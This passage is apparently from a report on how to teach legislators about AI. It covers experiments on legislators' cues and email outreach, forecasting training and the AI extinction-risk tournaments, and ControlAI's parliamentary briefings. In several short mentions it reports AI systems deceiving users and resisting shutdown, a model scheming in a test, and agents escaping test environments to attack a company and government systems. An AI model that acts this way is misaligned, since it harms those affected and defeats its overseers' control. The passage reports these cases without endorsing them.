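Briefing a legislator's officemate affected the legislator almost as much as briefing the legislator directly, and briefing both had more effect than the sum of the two effects. Cues from officemates mattered only for bills that reached the floor (8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for other bills). That fits older interview studies, in which legislators described asking a colleague for advice just before a vote. In the published paper, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer concludes that cues influence a large share of legislators' positions.

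The evidence for cues is less secure than the table suggests. In Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018), the estimated effect of an officemate's briefing is zero in the first year, so the result comes from the second. That year, an advocate from a veterans' interest group also briefed some legislators. The advocate's briefings had almost no effect on the legislators who heard them (0.7 points) but appeared to raise cosponsorship among their officemates by 4.4 points. An unpersuaded legislator is unlikely to persuade an officemate, so at least one of these estimates is probably wrong by several points.

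The advocate's poor result is also only weak evidence that legislators prefer information from their own staff. The caucus briefings had a larger estimated effect that year, 4.4 points, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out equal effects. The question is worth testing properly for AI, because outside groups with a position on regulation give many of the briefings.

If cues do spread information, an evaluation that measures only the people who attended a course will miss part of its effect. A trial that randomly assigns individuals within one legislature can also underestimate the effect, since some of the control group will learn some of the course's content from colleagues. Errors would spread in the same way, and a legislator who takes a cue never sees the evidence behind it.

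### Emails about AI to 7,300 legislators

The AI experiment in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all in the country. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a December webinar on AI policy.

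Some messages told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control message described the think tank and linked to its website. The messages also differed in framing, with some emphasising economic and technological competition and others emphasising ethics and social effects.

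Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control message, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. The two types of message did equally well. Legislators in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

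These are relative increases, and the abstract does not give the share of legislators who clicked or attended, so anyone planning a campaign cannot tell from it how many more legislators would engage. A 34% increase would mean about one more legislator for every hundred emailed if 3% of the control group had engaged, and about ten more if 30% had.

The experiment measured engagement, which comes very early in the chain from attendance to outcome, and did not test what anyone learned or believed afterwards. A legislator who clicks on a story may close it after a sentence, and one who attends a webinar may misunderstand it. The data support only the claim that stories attracted as much attention as expert information, although Schiff and Schiff write that stories were "at least as persuasive" and appear to help legislators "get up to speed quickly".

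A misleading story could attract just as many clicks as an accurate one, and even a true story can mislead readers who take it as typical. Robert Williams's arrest shows that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, but a legislator would need error rates and figures on police use to judge how often that happens. An organiser could sensibly use the story to bring legislators to a session and then teach the figures there. Another experiment would be needed to test whether the legislators would remember the figures or only the story.

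### As the parties take sides

AI was not yet a clearly partisan subject at the time of the webinar. Schiff and Schiff followed their emails with a survey in late 2021 and early 2022. It was answered by 129 legislators in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Large majorities of both parties also considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

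The parties disagreed more about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. Some legislators may see teaching officials about AI as a step towards bigger government, even if the organisers consider it neutral.

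Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state laws. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Some legislators disputed this, so the supporters emphasised transparency instead, and the bill passed unanimously. That year Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. In 2021, a group of Republicans there voted against a proposal that some employers also report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after a dispute over racial discrimination.

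The researchers conclude that the opportunity for bipartisan action has narrowed as legislators have connected AI to older disputes, lobbyists have become better organised and proposals have become stricter. That is plausible, but their evidence for a trend is limited. A single survey cannot show change over time, and although Illinois became more divided, Colorado became less so. Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition won more Republican support than its insurance law had a year earlier, though a bill's subject may matter as much as its date. Among local officials, Republican support for regulating AI rose between 2022 and 2023.

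If polarisation increases, the same briefing will have different effects on different legislators. Those whose party has taken a position will be more prone to motivated reasoning, and they can follow their party without studying the evidence. Zelizer's briefings worked mainly on likely supporters, even though the subject involved almost no partisan conflict. On a partisan subject, a course could teach everyone the same facts and still leave the parties further apart.

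Who teaches legislators about AI may matter. Republicans in the survey gave more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies, while both parties were about equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions about AI. Academics were the largest group of witnesses on Colorado's facial recognition bill, and none testified on the insurance bill. Two bills are too few to show that the academics made the difference, particularly since the insurance industry strongly opposed the insurance bill.

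Legislators can also learn from each other across party lines. In Zelizer's third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of new legislators discussed randomly chosen bills. Discussion increased support for the bills, and cosponsorship rose most among members outside the sponsor's party. Before discussion, legislators were less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor had a voting record similar to their own. Discussion nearly removed this difference. An organiser could try the same with AI bills by teaching members of both parties together and leaving them time to debate.

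Organisers may also be tempted to leave out topics that divide the parties. Idaho's legislators gave defendants the right to inspect the software, but they reached agreement partly by removing a requirement to show that it was free of bias. A course that avoided every disputed risk might be equally popular with both parties, but it would teach officials less about the risks they most need to judge.

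## Forecasting training and the tournament on AI extinction risk

Zelizer could see which bills legislators supported after a briefing, but not whether they were right to support them. Forecasting research avoids this problem because researchers can score forecasts against what happens. If an official gives a 70% chance that a government will fall by June, anyone can score that forecast in July. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for many such events and the organisers compare their scores. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue that these contests show who forecasts most accurately, and on which topics.

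The best evidence on training comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed, and the winner, the Good Judgment Project, tested its methods by randomly assigning volunteers to them.

### An hour or less of training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of that tournament. Volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could revise their answers as news arrived.

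Some volunteers received no training, while others took an online course of about 45 minutes. One version taught probability. Forecasters learned to start from a base rate, or how often similar events have happened before. For Berlusconi, that might be how often Italian governments fall within four months. They also learned to average estimates from several sources and to watch for overconfidence. The other version taught forecasters to imagine more ways events could unfold and to break a question into steps with a decision tree. The project later combined the two and added advice on political institutions, but the course never took more than an hour.

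Training improved accuracy in all four years. Among people who forecast alone and answered more than 30 questions, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10% or 11% better than the control group's in the first year, depending on the version of the training. The gains in the next three years were 12%, 6% and 7%. These gains equal about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of forecasters' scores.

The gain was modest in absolute terms. The project used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which answering 50% to every yes/no question scores 0.5. In the first year, training lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.38. A forecaster would improve about as much by giving the outcomes that occurred a 56% chance instead of 54%. Still, that is a good result for less than an hour of training, and the trained group kept its lead through a season of eight months or more.

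Training also reduced overconfidence without removing it. When forecasters declared an outcome certain soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that drew on base rates were more accurate, while the political principles as a group made no significant difference. But forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and questions with an obvious base rate may be easier to answer.

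### Teams, practice and feedback

The researchers also randomly assigned some volunteers to teams, whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning online. The table shows the average Brier scores (lower is better) that Mellers and colleagues report for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
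| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teams helped more than training did. The table probably understates the effect of training, because some people in the untrained groups had taken the scenario course a year earlier. The comparison between teams and individuals also does not fully isolate the effect of working in a team, because team members received extra instruction in holding each other to high standards of evidence.

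The researchers placed the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, called superforecasters, in five elite teams of 12. Their scores did not slip in the second year, which suggests that they had not merely been lucky. Because all of them were in elite teams, nobody knows how much the teams added to their ability and effort. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that the best forecasters were also more open-minded, reasoned better and treated forecasting as a skill that needs practice.

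The evidence that practice helps is weaker. A year's experience on its own made no significant difference. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both averaged a score of 0.39. People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, but they chose how often to revise, so they may have been keener or better informed. The trials cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because every forecaster could see their own score.

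These volunteers differed from typical officials. They all had degrees, 83% were men, and they took about two hours of tests to enter. By the fourth year they were spending around four hours a week on the tournament. US intelligence agencies had judged the questions relevant to national security, but the project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs, not government offices. It also did not measure whether better forecasts led to better decisions. The trials show that a short course can improve the judgement of motivated graduates who then keep forecasting for months. A committee member who takes the same course but makes no scored forecasts afterwards might gain much less.

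### Four months of argument about extinction

Geopolitical questions have past cases to learn from, and most are resolved within months. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, tried similar methods on much harder questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June through October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and later posts).

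According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The organisers could not reward accurate forecasts about the year 2100, so they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. This gave people a reason to understand the other side, but they could predict others' forecasts accurately without knowing whether those forecasts were right.

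The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, because no event would soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between the long-run and short-run forecasts would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late and suddenly.

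The format may have contributed too. In comments on the announcement, one former participant recalled often waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements properly.

An official should be careful about quoting 3% as the view of "the experts". About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on extinction risk. About half of the experts who began the tournament dropped out. Other groups give very different answers to similar questions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, whereas the audience at a Harvard event gave a chance of around 50% beforehand, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

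The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the choice of whom to ask. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but the institute did not test them the same way. Anyone who evaluates a course by asking officials to estimate extinction risk should use the same question format before and after.

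### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls. The institute found the concerned experts through referrals from the effective altruism movement and from staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, so they do not represent AI experts in general.

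Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours, and their median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

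Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so explaining the concepts may not bring people round. Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety research. For example, 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Field suggests that communication about AI safety should start with such concepts. But people may read more about AI because they are already worried, and the institute's sceptics learned the arguments without accepting them.

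The sceptics and the concerned group both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed mostly over speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

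The disagreement reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. Eight weeks of debate is unlikely to change such general assumptions.

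This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

People who disagree about the probability can still agree about policy. One sceptic argued that a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity warrant the same response, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between efforts to reduce existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Officials on a course can therefore discuss what to do without first agreeing on a probability.

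### How the near-term forecasts scored

The tournament also included questions about the next few years. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of 172 that had resolved. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the result AI achieved.

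| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. One participating superforecaster recalled that many colleagues had seen recent progress in AI as another round of hype. That view was reasonable after decades of predictions that hadn't come true, but it turned out to be wrong. Forecasting from the past works badly when the pace of change has increased.

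The experts' lead on these four questions is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and experts were further off than superforecasters on the cost of clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. An official who wants a forecast about AI would do better to ask a dozen informed people and take the median answer than to rely on the most impressive person.

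The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether more accurate forecasters held different views on extinction, and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks is a reason to distrust their forecasts of AI progress, but it does not show that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

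The institute now runs a standing panel, so it can track how the same people revise their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists and economists, and of the public. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions in August and September 2025. The experts included 97 research staff from policy think tanks, who do work more like that of officials than the earlier volunteers did.

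For one question in that wave, forecasters estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. Mathematicians can check any proposed solution, so these forecasts can eventually be scored.

Later waves asked about matters closer to AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers whether AI will speed up its own development. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the panel answered for a second time a question from summer 2025 on how AI will affect society by 2040. The panel also forecast how long a task AI will be able to complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Course organisers could ask officials the same questions and compare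 their answers and revisions with the panel's.

Policymakers should use the full results, since a summary can mislead. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's views on when AI would match superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report gave a very different picture from the institute's post. Good Judgment benefits if superforecasters remain hard to replace, but readers can check its complaint against the report.

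### Forecasting the steps before a catastrophe

The Good Judgment Project's training improved forecasts on questions that had base rates and quick answers. AI has never caused human extinction, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from, and they cannot learn from the result.

Scoring also fails for a single rare event. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave a 3% chance of extinction would have a Brier score of 0.0009, on the usual scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, and one who gave 0.38% would score about 0.00001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the first forecaster thought extinction about eight times as likely. Only a long series of similar cases could show which forecast was better, and no such series will ever exist for human extinction.

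One reply is that a catastrophe would probably have earlier steps, and people can forecast those. In the 2023 project, both sides looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who distrusted theory said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

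The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. The arithmetic of probability limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind:

Estimate now = (chance of the event × estimate if it happens) + (chance it does not × estimate if it does not)

The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. That person might drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it does not, which averages out at 25%. A sceptic at 0.12% can move up sharply only after an event they thought very unlikely. If they think an alarming event is 20% likely, it cannot logically raise their estimate above 0.6%. For an event to raise it to 12%, they must have given that event no more than a 1% chance.

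The indicators that are easiest to score may be the least informative about the danger. Both groups considered progress in many AI capabilities, and AI's near-term economic effects, to be weak cruxes. An official could forecast benchmark results very well and still learn little about whether AI systems will escape control.

Intermediate forecasts are more useful for officials' decisions, most of which do not depend on the state of the world in 2100. A legislator considering mandatory outside testing needs to judge whether testers will find serious faults that companies missed, and that question could be settled within a year. The legislator could also write down beforehand which finding would change their vote. The finding would have to be specific. In the 2026 break-ins, for example, Claude models did harm outside a test environment, which is different from a model copying itself to avoid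 shutdown. A legislator who had named either event in advance would know whether it had happened and would find it harder to explain away.

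## Briefings of British parliamentarians on AI extinction risk

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Since late 2024, its staff have briefed British parliamentarians on the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They record whether legislators will sign a public statement, and some supporters have gone on to propose new laws. The staff have described the campaign in detail, but nobody has tested whether it improved the judgement of the people they briefed.

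### From a cold email to a signature

About three people at ControlAI worked on the British campaign, and they began with no contacts in Parliament. They first approached parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, then wrote to many others and followed up persistently. Those who accepted received a briefing of about 45 minutes. The staff then asked them to sign the statement and suggest interested colleagues, and later encouraged supporters to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

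The statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI but warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. Finally, it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but does not mention a ban.

García Martínez, who led the briefings, reported the first results in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and updated them in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The table adds the share of signers that ControlAI (2026) gave for early 2026, and figures for May from an Effective Altruism Forum assessment by lgonza and a co-author.

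| Date | Briefings | Supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians | – | About 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | Over 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% |

Of the 140 first briefings, 126 were to parliamentarians and 14 were to their staff only. About 42% involved members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35% members of the House of Lords (peers), and 22% members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

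The later briefings seem to have been much more successful than the early ones. If a third of the first 70 parliamentarians signed and half of all 126 had signed by February, then about 40 of the later 56 (70%) signed. The true improvement was probably smaller, because some people may have signed months after an early briefing.

Many supporters also signed without being persuaded in a meeting. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings produced a supporter, that would account for fewer than 80 of the 125 supporters. Most of the others probably signed without a meeting or before theirs began.

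### What the briefers learned

García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. MPs typically had three to five staff, who were busy with constituency work. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". These are a campaigner's impressions rather than test results, but they suggest many legislators lacked basic information.

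Parliamentarians welcomed a setting where they could ask "silly questions". Many were surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down, it is not because engineers programmed them to. One assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. A private conversation can bring out such assumptions, which a lecture to a full room might not address.

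The briefers avoided jargon and used short claims that a parliamentarian could repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". They introduced extinction risk by showing who had signed a 2023 statement about it, because they thought legislators would trust Nobel laureates and company heads more than an unknown campaigner. Listing the signatories is a reasonable way to show that the risk deserves attention, but it does not show how widely experts disagree about the size of the risk.

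García Martínez also advises against dense technical detail, since legislators forget it and won't speak publicly about something they can't explain. But short claims easily lose their qualifications. A legislator may remember that an AI model schemed against its developers in a test, but not know how the test was set up.

Another lesson was to make a specific request. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" In later briefings, García Martínez introduced possible next steps earlier.

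The briefers refined their pitch as they went. García Martínez suggests keeping about 80% of it fixed, using the rest to try new arguments, and watching what resonates. She also insists on honesty, giving every party the same message, and admitting uncertainty. But a team that keeps whichever arguments win support will become more persuasive, not necessarily more accurate.

### Why count signatures

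García Martínez treats a public stance as better evidence than praise because parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. Signing the statement, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event takes more commitment than praise. This is a sensible improvement on feedback forms, which were too positive in the Sydney trial. Signing was more than a courtesy, since about half of the parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed did not sign.

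It also carried some political risk, at least at first. Staff and MPs who saw an early draft predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

However, a signature records agreement with the briefer. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign, and so could someone who puts it at 50% or who cares mainly about national security. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that success would include recognition of the threat and significant investment in British AI. Some other supporters may want less AI development, but the signatures don't show this difference.

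Asking for a public commitment so soon could harm later judgement, because a politician who has signed may find it harder to change position when new evidence appears. An evaluator could test this by showing signers and non-signers reassuring evidence a few months later, though the two groups probably differed beforehand.

### The bill, the amendment and the debates

ControlAI's role is clearest in the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which it drew up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. It would make it a crime to develop AI capable of neutralising or evading human authorities in ways that seriously damage national security, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

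Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter, published by ControlAI, urging the prime minister to support the bill. The government refused, although Figueiredo (2026) writes in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November, but such bills very rarely become law.

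ControlAI also helped Sobel draft an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, and a cross-party group of MPs tabled the amendment in March 2026. It would let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) also requires a report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

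The Commons held three votes on changes to the cybersecurity bill on 16 June, none of them on this amendment, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In July, Sobel urged the Lords in a PoliticsHome article to take up the amendment. The two Houses had not agreed on the bill's final text by early December, and UK Parliament lists the bill's next Lords stage for 7 December.

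The debates are harder to credit to ControlAI. The organisation writes that its coalition "led to" two debates in the House of Lords, both in January 2026. In the first, on 8 January, a peer urged the government to recognise an extinction threat, prevent superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban. Those requests closely match ControlAI's aims. But according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates, the peer also said that a book had inspired a lifelong interest in the subject.

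The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for help in preparing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). ControlAI can reasonably claim to have made such debates more likely, but it cannot show that its briefings were necessary for them.

### News, colleagues and selection

The campaign had no comparison group, and parliamentarians selected themselves at every stage. Those who accepted a meeting were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the emails. Among those briefed, the most worried were probably the most likely to sign, and the most committed signers were the most likely to speak in a debate. A rate of one in two among people who accepted a meeting therefore does not predict the result of briefing everyone in Parliament.

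Parliamentarians also influenced each other. García Martínez recalls that recruitment was slow until about ten people had signed, steady up to 40 or 50, and faster after that. Supporters introduced colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. Legislators in Zelizer's experiments also seemed to take cues from officemates. The higher success rate of the later briefings may therefore be due as much to the names already on the statement as to better explanations.

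AI was also in the news throughout this period. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made parliamentarians more receptive. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The attack came too late to explain the 125 signatures collected by May, but it may explain some of the support for the bill in September.

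Two Commons committees responded to such incidents through their own inquiries. House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is one committee's letter of 4 September to the AI minister about the escaped agents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, pointed to agents that had broken out of tests and entered government systems. Parliament would probably have paid more attention to AI safety in 2026 even without ControlAI.

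### A comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author try to supply a benchmark by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Their assessment is not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on a draft. They disclose this and invite criticism.

According to the assessment, ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate among comparable campaigns, and with fewer resources than any of them. The claim about speed is plausible, since ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained 246 in about five and a half years. But Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, so by the assessment's figures it gained 22 to 45 supporters per worker each year, compared with about 31 for ControlAI.

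The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI's 125 supporters included only about 46 MPs. ControlAI's result is still impressive for an unfamiliar subject, because the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a cause that most of the public already supported.

However, a campaign can win supporters quickly without being correct. The comparison includes Zero Hour, which wants stronger climate laws, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, whose MPs opposed policies to cut emissions. Both won support from parliamentarians, but counting their supporters can show only which campaign recruited better, not which group of politicians judged the evidence better.

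### The case for speaking about extinction

ControlAI's best reply is that legislators cannot judge a risk they have never heard of. It aims first to make the problem widely known, so that politicians can discuss it openly and then consider solutions. Its staff told parliamentarians what prominent scientists had publicly warned, instead of softening the message to win more signatures. Without such briefings, legislators would hear mainly from companies. In AI meetings with ministers at the lead department, lgonza and a co-author counted almost nine industry representatives for each participant from outside industry, though ControlAI mostly met backbenchers, not ministers.

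This is a good argument for briefing legislators, and the low level of knowledge the staff found supports it, but it is a weaker argument for ControlAI's conclusion. García Martínez writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". This prediction is disputed, but a parliamentarian who hears it from the only AI expert they meet may take it as settled.

Critics think that presenting AI as an extinction risk misdirects legislators. Parliament has limited time, and AI already harms people through fraud, deepfakes and unfair automated decisions. A law aimed only at the most powerful systems could fail to address much of this harm. Some parliamentarians also told García Martínez that technology executives were exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. She answered that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak out, had given the same warning, and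 that some employees had risked losing millions of dollars to do so.

Others in Parliament want a broader law. The joint committee on human rights called for one to protect people's rights (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). In a June debate, a peer wanted a bill that would serve citizens, creative workers and consumers (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), the government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should cover.

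These demands came while ControlAI's campaign was at its most visible, so concern about extinction clearly did not stop other concerns from being raised. It could still have drawn some attention away from them. A researcher could check whether, after signing, signatories asked fewer parliamentary questions about fraud or discrimination than similar colleagues who had not signed. Whether any such shift was a mistake would depend partly on how large the extinction risk is.

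### Drawing lots for briefing dates

ControlAI held about ten meetings a month in Britain, so it could not have briefed everyone at once. It could therefore have run a waiting-list trial by assigning briefing dates at random, much as the Sydney researchers did for their six agencies.

Suppose 120 parliamentarians had agreed in early 2025 to be briefed. Staff could have briefed 60 of them, chosen at random, over the next six months and the other 60 afterwards. An outside researcher would have asked both groups the same questions just before the second group's briefings began. Neither prior interest in AI nor the news could then explain a clear difference between the groups.

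The researcher would also need to invite both groups, in the same way, to sign the statement. If only the briefed group were invited, the researcher could not separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of being asked. If 50% of the briefed group and 10% of the waiting group signed, the estimated effect of the briefing would be 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

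Signatures would still measure only agreement, so the researcher could add factual questions, forecasts that resolve within months, and examples of strong and weak evidence. With 60 people in each group, the trial would reliably detect an improvement of about half a standard deviation, roughly what the Pakistani recruits gained in their public policy exam. It could easily miss a smaller improvement, especially if many parliamentarians did not answer.

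Briefed parliamentarians might also persuade colleagues who were still waiting for their briefings, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning briefing dates to whole groups of close colleagues would reduce this problem but require more participants. As in Sydney, the comparison would end once everyone had started the briefings, so it could not measure effects on laws that take years to pass.

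ControlAI could still run such a trial elsewhere. It plans to work in every G7 country, and where it has briefed few legislators, it could choose at random whom to invite from the start.

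## AI boot camps, demonstrations, simulations and technical fellows

ControlAI briefs parliamentarians one at a time and asks for a signature. Many other programmes teach officials in groups, show them AI systems, have them play out a crisis, or place an expert in their office. There is plenty of demand for these programmes. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. Samuel Hammond, an AI policy specialist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said congressional staff often arrive with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

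### Three days at Stanford

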